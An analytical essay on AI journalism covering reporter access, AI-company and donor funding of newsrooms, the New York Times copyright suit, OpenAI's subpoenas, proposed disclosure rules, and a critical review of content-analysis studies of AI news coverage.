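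Aaronson's refusal to work with Metz is a clear case of a reporter losing access over a story, but Aaronson was only one of many sources. A loose community can only advise its members not to speak to someone, and ZMD ignored that advice. Because a company can order its whole staff not to speak, Metz risked less than a reporter who offends OpenAI. If the model is right, reporters have less to lose by being harsh about safety groups than about AI companies, even if they like both equally.

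None of these cases can confirm the model, because its main prediction is that some damaging stories never appear. Every case here involves someone who published, and reporters who dropped a story to protect their access are unlikely to say so.

### The companies' case

A threshold of zero also means that a reporter loses no access by publishing a weak story. Companies can point to real mistakes by their critics. In *Empire of AI*, Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. WIRED (2025) reported that Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, had alerted her to the error. Hao (2025) explained that a Chilean government document had given cubic metres as litres, which understated the residents' use by a factor of 1,000. On the correct figures, the data centre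 could use about 5.33 billion litres a year and the residents used about 5.10 billion, a ratio of roughly 1.05.

Hao corrected the book, thanked Masley and accepted that a basic check of the figures would have caught the mistake. The mistake concerned a different company and came from an official document, so it was unrelated to her exclusion from OpenAI. Still, a company that finds such an error in a bestseller will reasonably wonder what else is wrong. But refusing to talk to reporters is a bad remedy, because replying before publication is the easiest way to remove a mistake.

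Cooperation does not guarantee a fair account either. Metz interviewed the journalist Kelsey Piper for his article on Slate Star Codex and wrote that she felt discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair. Piper told ZMD that she had actually said journalists should find out which side was right. When Metz asked whether the blog drew people into right-wing extremism, she had suggested he check its annual reader survey. Metz says he went over everything with her before publication and that she objected only afterwards. Disagreements like this are a good reason for sources to record their interviews or answer in writing, and for reporters to agree to this.

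Companies also have legitimate secrets. They should not describe a security flaw before it is fixed or reveal what users typed, and their lawyers will not want them to discuss a case in court. News organisations behave similarly. The *Times* declined to comment when Lightcap criticised its demand for ChatGPT logs, and its podcast hosts would not give Altman their opinion of the lawsuit.

Confidentiality might justify Anthropic's decision not to name the second government website, if naming it would have exposed a weakness there. It is a much worse excuse for any delay in telling the Philadelphia police. Anthropic couldn't have reported the tip before noticing it, which explains part of the delay. But once it knew, it could have told the police privately without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

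## Who pays for AI reporting, and the disputes over influence

Many newsrooms have accepted money from AI companies, which can also offer them access. Other publishers are suing the same companies. Donors who worry about AI risk pay some reporters' salaries. People on each side of the argument about AI accuse the other side of buying coverage.

### Publishers that sue and publishers that sell

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had trained AI models on millions of its articles without permission. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) lists the other news plaintiffs as the Daily News, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis. OpenAI's defence is fair use, an American legal rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent. The New Indian Express' *US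 government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration had sided with OpenAI. By early November the judge had not ruled on whether the case needed a trial.

The dispute covers 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). American law normally sets a minimum of $750 for each infringed work, so if the publishers won completely, damages could in theory reach $8.1 billion, though a court might count far fewer works. OpenAI accused the *Times* of seeking "an undeserved payday". The publishers fear losing their readers to chatbots, and some people at OpenAI thought that fear was justified. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive", according to *Unsealed OpenAI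 emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

A publisher suing AI companies benefits if readers and judges think badly of them, but it doesn't obviously benefit from stories about extinction. The case depends on whether the companies' copying was lawful and whether it damaged the market for news. Whether a model could escape its makers' control is irrelevant to both questions. Talk of AI's enormous power might even help the defendants, since AI companies sometimes argue that paying for articles would make America lose its lead over China. The lawsuit is therefore a good reason to check the *Times*'s reporting on copyright, but a weaker reason to distrust its reporting on AI risk claims.

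Other publishers sell their articles to AI companies. News Corp signed an agreement with OpenAI in May 2024 that could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to its own newspaper, the *Wall Street Journal*. A year later the *Times* licensed its articles to Amazon while continuing to sue OpenAI. The news site Axios disclosed its own agreement with OpenAI at the end of its article *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. OpenAI can use part of Axios's archive, and it helps pay for new local editions and supplies some AI tools. Most publishers keep their terms secret, so readers usually can't tell how much of an outlet's income comes from an AI company.

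### Newsroom grants from OpenAI and Microsoft

Richard Tofel used to run the business side of ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, called OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism and said it had given newsrooms $25 million in cash over a few years. The largest grants went through two non-profits, the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, which pass money on to local news organisations. Part of each grant came as credits, which newsrooms can spend only on the donor companies' products.

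| Date | Payer | Recipient | Cash | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $5 million | $5 million |
| October 2024 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Lenfest Institute | $5 million | $5 million |
| 2026 | OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $5 million | $3 million |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Lenfest Institute | $5 million | $5 million |

Most of this money pays for engineers and software. Axios reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* that the first five newsrooms in the Lenfest programme each received $500,000 to hire an AI specialist for two years. The Philadelphia Inquirer planned a conversational search of its archives, and The Seattle Times wanted help selling advertisements. The agreement did not let the companies train models on the newspapers' articles. ProPublica, The Boston Globe and three others joined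 in May 2025. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that when the programme expanded again in September 2026, OpenAI alone paid for the new round.

An editor who depends on OpenAI for half a million dollars may hesitate to offend it, even though none of these grants pays anyone to write about the company. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires donors to agree to the editorial independence of the newsrooms it supports, which rules out open interference but can't stop an editor from being cautious. Tofel has often seen editors resist funders and expects many to do so again, but he thinks the temptation to give in grows with the size of the gift. He also thinks OpenAI treats the grants as marketing that might soften demands for regulation. Tom Rubin, who oversees the company's dealings with publishers, told Axios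 that the partnerships serve OpenAI's mission, and both could be true. The sums are small for OpenAI, which by Tofel's estimate spent about as much on a single congressional primary in Manhattan as it had given newsrooms through Lenfest.

### The publisher's speech

OpenAI also supports WAN-IFRA, a world association of news publishers. Its training programme has served more than 165 newsrooms, according to figures OpenAI (2026) published in September. WAN-IFRA still chose A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of the *New York Times*, to give the opening speech at its June 2026 congress in Marseille, where he accused AI companies of "a brazen theft of intellectual property".

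A. G. Sulzberger argued in *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news* that AI companies pay for engineers, chips and electricity but expect to take articles for free. Private investment in American AI reached nearly $350 billion in 2025. From the few licensing deals with known terms, he estimated that less than half of 1 per cent of that (under $1.75 billion) went to the people whose work trains the models. The *Times* had spent more than $20 million on its lawsuit, which most newspapers could not afford. He also criticised Anthropic for being unwilling to pay for journalism despite its reputation for ethics.

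Early in his speech, Sulzberger mentioned that AI might help someone carry out a biological attack and that people might not be able to control AI, then turned to what he called narrower questions about news. He attacked the AI companies for taking property and weakening journalism, but he neither endorsed nor dismissed AI risk claims. Counting his speech as press hostility to those claims would confuse anger at AI companies with doubt about their warnings.

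Two weeks later, Hertsgaard complained in *The Nation* that hardly anyone had reported the speech (*Why Aren't Newsrooms Covering This AI Speech?*, 2026). He found coverage in *Le Monde*, *Variety* and *Press Gazette*, and excerpts on *The Seattle Times*' opinion page. The *Times* itself had issued only a press release. He thought the likely reason was newspapers' old custom of avoiding stories about themselves or their competitors.

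The complaint is partly wrong, because the news agency AFP covered the speech. The Jakarta Post ran AFP's report as *New York Times publisher slams AI companies' 'brazen theft' from news outlets* (2026), and Uganda's New Vision also carried it. But this coverage does little to explain why large American newsrooms ignored the speech. The Seattle Times had received a Lenfest grant and Le Monde had licensed its articles to OpenAI in 2024, yet both are among Hertsgaard's exceptions. This counts against the suspicion that newsrooms with money from AI companies preferred to stay quiet. Hertsgaard's own explanation fits better because it also accounts for the silence of The New York Times, which had no reason to protect OpenAI.

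### Tarbell and its donors

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a non-profit, founded in 2022, that pays people to report on AI. Its fellowship lasts a year, with three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, *Fellowship*). Time, NBC News, Bloomberg, The Guardian and the Los Angeles Times have taken fellows. An advertisement for the 2027 fellowship offers $75,000 to $135,000 (Tech Jobs for Good, *The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism Jobs*). Tarbell also gives grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for single reporting projects. The six topics for one grant round included accountability reporting on leading AI companies, AI in the military and AI's effects on jobs, but none was specifically about the technology's benefits (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*).

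Nearly all of Tarbell's money comes from people who worry about AI risk. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million in income from 2022 to 2026. About $23.1 million of it, or 89 per cent, came from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), a foundation that manages the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $2.1 million, and the Future of Life Institute, which he helped to found, gave $150,000.

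In October 2026 Tarbell promised to spend $10 million on grants to newsrooms by the end of 2027, up from roughly $400,000 committed over the previous four years. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that the first $480,000 would go to *Machine Gods*, a podcast at the American public broadcaster NPR by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, formerly of *Hard Fork*. NPR would get another $250,000 for reporting on politics, money and power. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, described two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Roose said Tarbell had not interfered when Newton worked with it before.

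Tarbell's total income is close to the $25 million in cash that OpenAI has given American newsrooms. OpenAI mostly pays for tools, while Tarbell pays for the reporting itself. OpenAI can expect gratitude from the newsrooms it funds, but Tarbell's donors have a more direct way to influence coverage of AI, even if they never use it.

### The NBC story and OpenAI's complaint

In 2025, as part of a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, one of its founders, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to non-profits that had criticised it. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes those received by Encode and The Midas Project, which supported SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. The two groups said OpenAI wanted private messages about the bill and information about their funders. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, said OpenAI had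 also demanded all his organisation's communications with journalists.

Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics had ties to competitors. He said that having a sheriff deliver the papers was standard procedure. Encode's Nathan Calvin called it an attempt to "intimidate critics into silence", in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. Whatever OpenAI intended, a demand that a large company's lawyers consider routine can take up much of the time of a three-person group like Encode.

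In October 2025, NBC News published a story on OpenAI's legal threats that included the Future of Life Institute. The institute was a donor to Tarbell, which was paying the reporter's salary through a fellowship. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* dates the institute's gift to 2024. NBC did not disclose the connection when the story appeared.

In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) reported in December that OpenAI had then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and that NBC had quietly added a note about the connection to the story. Crosson replied that fellows and their newsrooms had "total autonomy" and that Tarbell never directed assignments or angles. He found it "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of responding to its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg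 and The Verge's parent company also said that the newsrooms' editors supervised the fellows. OpenAI declined to comment.

OpenAI was right that NBC should have disclosed the connection. An organisation that the story presented as a target of legal threats had helped to fund the reporter's employer, and readers needed to know that from the start. The institute's $150,000 was under 1 per cent of Tarbell's income to date, but some of Tarbell's income arrived after the story, and Tallinn's gifts were a further link. Crosson's firewall may well have worked, but readers who did not know about the funding could not judge whether it had.

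OpenAI's complaint did not weaken the story. According to Tani, the company objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. Kwon had publicly defended the subpoenas, so their existence was not in doubt. If a donor had invented or exaggerated the story, OpenAI could have pointed to the false passage, and it had the most reason to look for one.

### Politico, Horizon and the donor's new name

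In October 2023, Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon into Open Philanthropy, the donor behind most of Tarbell's budget. It was the first of a series listed in the *Catalogue of POLITICO reports and other cited articles*. According to Fortune (2023), Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Politico said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created". Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from more immediate problems.

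Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because the fellows worked on policies in which their funder had an interest. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quoted both his criticism and Horizon's defence that its programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for ideology. Open Philanthropy had been more open about its aims when it advertised its own earlier fellowship. It called managing the long-term effects of technologies such as AI one of its top priorities and sought people with an interest or expertise in them, and a funder that selects people this way does not need to tell them what to think.

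Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, and it overlaps with AI safety. A post on its forum, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, objected that Politico's article made effective altruists look as if they were extending "shadowy tendrils" into government. The first person to reply accepted that there was something to discuss, and asked whether funders' efforts to gain influence inside AI companies created problems. They also noted a campaigner's claim that many funders would not pay for public campaigns to pause AI because they feared losing that influence.

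Stretton had described the fellows as people whom the AI industry was "inserting" into Congress. By 2025, OpenAI's allies were attacking the same foundation's grants as the work of the industry's enemies. Each charge has some basis, because the foundation had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and also paid for warnings about what such companies were building. The two charges imply opposite biases, so knowing who funded the work is not enough to predict its bias.

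Tani reports that critical coverage, especially Politico's, had bothered Open Philanthropy. During 2025 the foundation hired more people with experience in political communications and changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Its director of communications, Naina Bajekal, had been executive editor of Time, which has had four Tarbell fellows. Tani does not establish that the coverage caused the name change. Still, readers may not realise that the foundation in a 2023 investigation is also the one behind a 2026 podcast. Reporters can avoid this confusion by giving both names.

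### The Washington Examiner's review of Tarbell

The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* appeared around the time Tani was asking questions. It reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most common subjects. It also found some positive stories, but noted that the same reporters often wrote negative ones. For example, a fellow at the South China Morning Post reported that AI had made a Chinese company's research more efficient, and a few days later covered a study suggesting that flattering chatbots might harm people's mental health.

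The review did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters. Reporters who cover AI write about safety and regulation whoever pays them, so the finding would suggest donor influence only if fellows did so more than their colleagues. The subjects listed also fit the accusation poorly. They include deepfakes, cheating, eating disorders, bigotry in AI models and the electricity that data centres use. These are mostly the present harms that critics of extinction warnings accuse the donors of ignoring.

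The *Examiner* made a better point about staffing. NBC News announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow started work. A newsroom that is cutting jobs but can get a reporter to cover AI for free will probably publish more about AI and less about other subjects. The donors' money would then affect coverage even if every article were fair.

*Dossier*'s *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a bitter attack on Tarbell, argues that Tarbell's judges make an editorial decision when they choose which proposals to fund, even though Tarbell says it never sees a grant-funded story before publication. This is correct, and it limits what any firewall can do. The same limit applies to a company that pays for newsroom software and to every foundation that pays for journalism about health or climate. But *Dossier* is wrong to treat selection as proof that the resulting articles are propaganda.

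### Evidence that money changed coverage

The obvious test of influence is to compare funded and unfunded reporters who cover the same subject for the same outlet, with the articles judged by people who don't know who was funded. Even then, a difference could arise because Tarbell chooses people who already worry about AI, or because its training and money change how they write. A panel scores applications for Tarbell's reporting grants, so a researcher could separate these two causes by comparing journalists who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The sample would be small, because at *Dossier*'s average of $7,600 an article, the whole $400,000 that Tarbell committed over four years would have paid for only about 50 articles.

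A test of the grants from AI companies could compare newspapers before and after they received money. Suppose that 40 per cent of a group of newspapers' stories about OpenAI were critical before a grant and 30 per cent afterwards, while at similar newspapers without a grant the share fell from 40 to 35 per cent. These figures are invented. The estimated effect of the money would be

(30 − 40) − (35 − 40) = −5 percentage points.

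Subtracting the change at the unfunded newspapers removes the effect of anything that influenced all the newspapers, such as a quiet year for scandals. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the funding, which might not be true if OpenAI chose newspapers that were already becoming friendlier.

A simple count of corrections would be misleading evidence of whether funded reporters make more mistakes. OpenAI, unlike a small campaign group, has lawyers and a press office to demand corrections, so errors that hurt the company are more likely to get corrected. A fairer test would be for independent checkers to verify a random sample of articles by funded reporters and by others.

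No published study appears to have made any of these comparisons. The best available evidence on accuracy is a testimonial from Marius Hobbhahn, a safety researcher whom several Tarbell journalists had interviewed. He wrote on Manifund that they had usually read the relevant paper, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than other reporters he had dealt with. He was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time, and he is the kind of source its donors would want treated well. His opinion is informed, but a company that Tarbell's fellows had investigated might give a different one.

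There is slightly more evidence about stories that a donor would dislike. Tani found that some fellows' work had been positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Criticism of Anthropic suggests some independence, given Coefficient Giving's ties to the company, but a critical investigation of Coefficient Giving itself would be much stronger evidence. On the other side, The Seattle Times printed excerpts from a speech that accused its own benefactors of theft. These examples show that funding does not always prevent critical coverage, but not how often it does, since dropped stories stay hidden.

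Funding has affected how many reporters cover AI, and it probably affects which subjects they choose. Nobody has shown that it changed what funded reporters concluded, in either direction.

### One rule for disclosure

Nobody can yet measure how much these interests influence coverage, so readers need to know what they are. Tofel advises newsrooms that build tools with an AI company's money to name the company as well as the non-profit that passed the money on. The same principle works for reporting. When first published, a story should name anyone with a stake in its subject who paid for the story, pays the outlet or is in court against the outlet. In the cases here, the rule would require the following.

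| Coverage | What readers should learn |
|---|---|
| NBC on OpenAI's subpoenas | Tarbell paid the reporter, and the Future of Life Institute had funded Tarbell |
| The *New York Times* on OpenAI | The newspaper is suing the company |
| Axios on OpenAI | The company licenses its archive and helps to fund its local editions |
| The Seattle Times on OpenAI or Microsoft | Both companies funded its AI fellowship |
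| *Machine Gods* on AI regulation | Tarbell gave $480,000, and most of Tarbell's money comes from Coefficient Giving |
| TBPN on OpenAI or a rival | OpenAI owns the show |

Axios comes close to this standard, though its disclosure gives no amounts. Transformer, a publication that Tarbell runs, names Coefficient Giving as its main funder in its *Editorial standards and ethics*. Tarbell discloses its donors above $10,000 and asks newsrooms to acknowledge its support. But the usual line at the end of an article names only Tarbell, and *Dossier* is right that most readers have never heard of Tarbell. A newspaper that thanked the American Journalism Project for a grant without mentioning OpenAI would leave its readers equally uninformed. Newsrooms should not withhold a disclosure because it might reduce readers' trust in them.

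The rule also has to cover people who comment on these disputes. Tofel tells his readers that he occasionally consults for the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute. When Tani asked a leading thinker on ethics in non-profit media about the Tarbell fellowships, the person declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

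## What studies of AI news content have found

Researchers have studied AI news through content analysis, which means coding a sample of news items by fixed rules and counting the results. They have found that coverage was mostly favourable before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became more worried afterwards. Many people in the technology industry think reporters are relentlessly negative about AI, while critics of the industry think reporters repeat whatever companies tell them, and the counts so far don't fully support either view. Human extinction comes up in a small minority of stories, and nobody seems to have counted how often reporters attack the people who warn about it.

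### Coverage before ChatGPT

The usual evidence that companies lead AI coverage comes from Britain. Nielsen reports that J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute studied British AI news in 2018 and found that nearly 60 per cent of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found that most of the studies described favourable coverage focused on economics. The British figures suggest that companies largely chose the subjects, but they are weaker evidence that reporters believed the companies, since an article about a new product can also criticise it.

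Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined how reporters handled AI in 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022. The *Wall Street Journal* published 100 of them, the *New York Times* 60 and the *Washington Post* 48. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables and agreed with each other much more often than they would have by chance.

Benefits predominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. But the *Journal*, which supplied almost half the sample, was much more favourable to AI than the other two newspapers. If each newspaper counted equally, the shares would be about 42 and 40 per cent, so most of the gap comes from the *Journal*'s larger number of articles.

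Tone also varied with the sources. In 52 articles, reporters cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, who were either selling it or developing it at a university. About 71 per cent of these articles emphasised benefits. The share fell to 46 per cent when reporters cited other people as well, and to 12 per cent when they cited only outsiders or nobody. This fits the complaint that reporters are credulous, but the sources may not have caused the tone, because a reporter who already plans a critical story will look for critics to quote. Even when reporters cited only interested parties, 38 per cent of the articles in the *Times* emphasised costs, compared with 7 per cent in the *Journal*.

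Vicsek and colleagues call the coverage cautious, meaning that it contained few grand promises. Complaints that AI had fallen short of expectations were more common, and 53 per cent of the articles mentioned its shortcomings. Such criticism is almost the opposite of alarm about AI's power. The elite American newspapers mostly neglected the extinction argument that year. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared. Activists of any kind appeared in eight of the 208 articles.

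### Before and after the launch

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch with coverage in the six months after it. They gathered 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India, and used a computer program to label "semantic frames" in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A semantic frame is a standard description of a kind of situation and the roles in it. The Warning frame, for example, includes a speaker who gives the warning and the topic of the warning.

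Frames related to danger appeared in 37.7 per cent of articles before the launch and in 44.8 per cent after it. The Warning frame's share of all frames tripled. Two people coded 400 of the sentences containing danger frames by hand, half from each period. By one coder's count, the share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35 to 64 per cent, and by the other's from 31 to 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from specific worries such as fraud, but vague threats also roughly doubled.

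Ryazanov and colleagues think the coverage became much more alarmist. But a reporter who writes that someone has warned about AI is not necessarily alarmed. Their sample ran until 31 May 2023, so it includes the open letter calling for a pause and the first day of coverage of the extinction statement. More people were issuing warnings, so accurate reporting would have used the word "warn" more often. The mix of outlets also changed. The sample contained an average of 132 articles a month before the launch and 842 after it, and only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles came from the earlier period. Some of the change in tone may have come from outlets that had written little about AI before.

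A similar problem affects the "AI anxiety" index for headlines in *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024). The study covered 1,682 headlines published between June 2022 and May 2023 in five national and five regional newspapers from Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. It scored each headline on nine features, including whether AI was the grammatical subject, whether AI did something human, whether the headline mentioned a danger, and whether it used questions or the future tense. It then combined these features into one score using principal component analysis, which condenses related variables into a few.

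After ChatGPT's launch, the average anxiety score rose by 10.59 per cent, falling by 6.82 per cent in the national newspapers and rising by 61.41 per cent in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms which suddenly took up the subject had less expertise in it. That is plausible, but the regional figure is inflated by a change in which newspapers supplied the headlines. By their counts, *La Voz de Galicia*, the newspaper with the lowest anxiety score, supplied roughly three quarters of the regional headlines before the launch and about a third after it. That change would have raised the regional average even if no newspaper had changed how it wrote. They report increases of 16 to 59 per cent for four individual regional newspapers, all below the increase for the group.

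The nine features also had an internal consistency of 0.587, below the minimum of 0.7 that researchers usually want, so it is unclear whether they all measure the same thing. A headline can gain points for being easy to read. Positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones after the launch, although the gap had narrowed.

Sanguinetti and Palomo also treat talk of AI escaping human control as a misconception. They illustrate AI anxiety with Harari's statement that AI is an alien intelligence that might destroy civilisation. A headline that accurately reported such a claim would therefore tend to score as anxious, though someone who thinks the danger is real could take the same score as a sign of good reporting.

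### How often extinction comes up

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the broadest count of AI harms in the news, covering 27 countries. The researchers searched a global news database for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They excluded corporate and technical blogs and outlets without a usable rating of political bias, and could download 42,853 of the remaining articles. They then used the language model GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could count in more than one category.

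| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, weapons instructions | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

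Existential risk ranked fifth of six, at 7.2 per cent. That is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 per cent of everything the researchers downloaded. This is hard to reconcile with the view that extinction crowds out other worries in the news. The critics could reply that a few front-page stories matter more than a thousand short items, and that a simple count does not reflect this.

The ranking is approximate. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 of the harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly with each other, but GPT-4o matched their codes much less well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the right items it found with the share of its choices that were right, averaged 0.60 out of 1. Allaham and colleagues therefore kept only the six of their 12 categories in which the model found at least 70 per cent of the items the humans had found, so "fifth of six" leaves out half the categories. In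 some of the six, more than a third of the model's labels differed from the humans', though many of its alternatives were reasonable.

Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risk more often than those on the left, in 9.1 per cent of their articles against 6.8 per cent. The same team found a related difference within the United States in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). That study analysed 12,385 articles about AI's harms, published over the same period in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It used a different list of seven risk categories, and this time GPT-4o's F1 score against human coding was 0.90.

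The study compared outlets by political leaning only in the United States, where it had 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. In the category for failures and limits of AI systems, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about unreliable products, such as chatbots with guardrails that break easily, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control. Both kinds of story count as concern about AI safety, although stories about unreliable products suggest that AI doesn't work well enough to be trusted, while those about extinction suggest that it may become too powerful to stop.

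The right-leaning group supplied only about 460 articles. The researchers did not count extinction separately, so the difference in emphasis comes from examples they read. Their broad categories also grouped very different complaints together. Right-leaning outlets led on malicious use of AI, at 43.1 per cent of their articles, but that category included accusations that the government was using AI to "push a leftist agenda". Allaham and colleagues left it to future research to examine how outlets frame each risk. The study shows that some right-leaning outlets covered the risk of extinction, but not whether they took it seriously.

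### Whether North American coverage is unusually gloomy

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, tested whether North American newspapers are especially worried about AI or negative in general. They collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American outlets were Canada's *Globe and Mail* and the three dailies that Vicsek and colleagues studied. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI. Two language models stated the moral of each story in a sentence, reduced it to a few keywords and rated the story as negative, neutral or positive.

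About 33 per cent of North American AI stories were negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent elsewhere. But a larger share of the North American comparison articles, about 41 per cent, were negative. North American AI stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, such as one about risk or responsibility. This gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative the stories were. They concluded that North American caution about AI mostly reflects a general tendency towards negative news.

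Their comparison does not quite support this. The 4,000 articles had all matched a search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" but turned out to be mainly about something else, so they are not a sample of news in general. The instructions to the models also asked how each story represented AI. If the models followed them, the 41 per cent figure may mean that North American newspapers portray AI even more negatively when they mention it in passing. The adjustment is doubtful for a similar reason. A story with a cautionary moral about AI will usually also portray AI negatively, so adjusting for negative portrayal removes much of the cautionary content too. The contrast between regions is more secure, but it might arise because newspapers elsewhere, such as the state newspaper *China Daily*, are unusually favourable to AI.

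In a study summarised by the University of Manchester, João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* and *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found fascination with ChatGPT alongside a good deal of unease, and they doubt that the coverage is well described as either hype or gloom. They call it a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI in the news, and journalists both report on the struggle and take part in it. All three newspapers tended to present AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain.

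Magalhães thinks this sense of inevitability served the large technology companies, even when the stories were critical. He argued that journalists should have given more space to people who call for "radical resistance" to how companies develop and release AI. This matters for campaigners who want a halt, because even repeated frightening stories can leave readers thinking that nobody could stop AI.

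### Reconciling the results

The studies seem to disagree more than they do, because the researchers counted different things at different times.

| Study | Period | What the researchers coded | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues, as cited by Nielsen | 2018 | British articles and their sources | Nearly 60% of articles concerned industry products or announcements |
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | 208 articles in three US dailies | 46% emphasised benefits and 37% costs |
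| Ryazanov and colleagues | June 2022 to May 2023 | 49,120 sentences from 18 free news sites | Articles with danger frames rose from 37.7% to 44.8% |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | June 2022 to May 2023 | 1,682 headlines in ten newspapers | Anxiety index rose by 10.59%, but positive headlines stayed ahead |
| Magalhães and Smit, as described by the University of Manchester | June 2020 to September 2023 | Discourse in three newspapers | AI appeared inevitable, with an uncertain course |
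| Piper and Pearman | January 2022 to September 2024 | 8,924 AI articles in 12 outlets | About 33% were negative in North America and 13–15% elsewhere |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | Harms in 16,312 articles | 7.2% mentioned existential risk |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | Harms in 12,385 articles | Right-leaning US outlets put more stress on extinction |

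The results differ partly because the studies cover different periods. The most favourable results mostly come from before ChatGPT, when there were fewer stories and many were about products. The kind of outlet also matters. Ryazanov and colleagues left out sites that require a subscription, including the *New York Times* and *Washington Post*, and paywalls blocked many of the articles that Allaham and colleagues tried to download. Findings about free sites may therefore not hold for the newspapers that politicians read.

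The unit of analysis probably matters as much. If a newspaper prints a story headed "AI tool speeds up cancer screening", and the tenth paragraph quotes a doctor's warning about missed tumours, someone who codes headlines will count the story as positive. Vicsek and colleagues would probably put it among the articles that emphasise benefits. But Ryazanov and colleagues would count it among articles with danger frames because of the warning, and Allaham and colleagues would add the warning to their collection of harms. Nearly half of articles can therefore mention danger while most headlines are positive.

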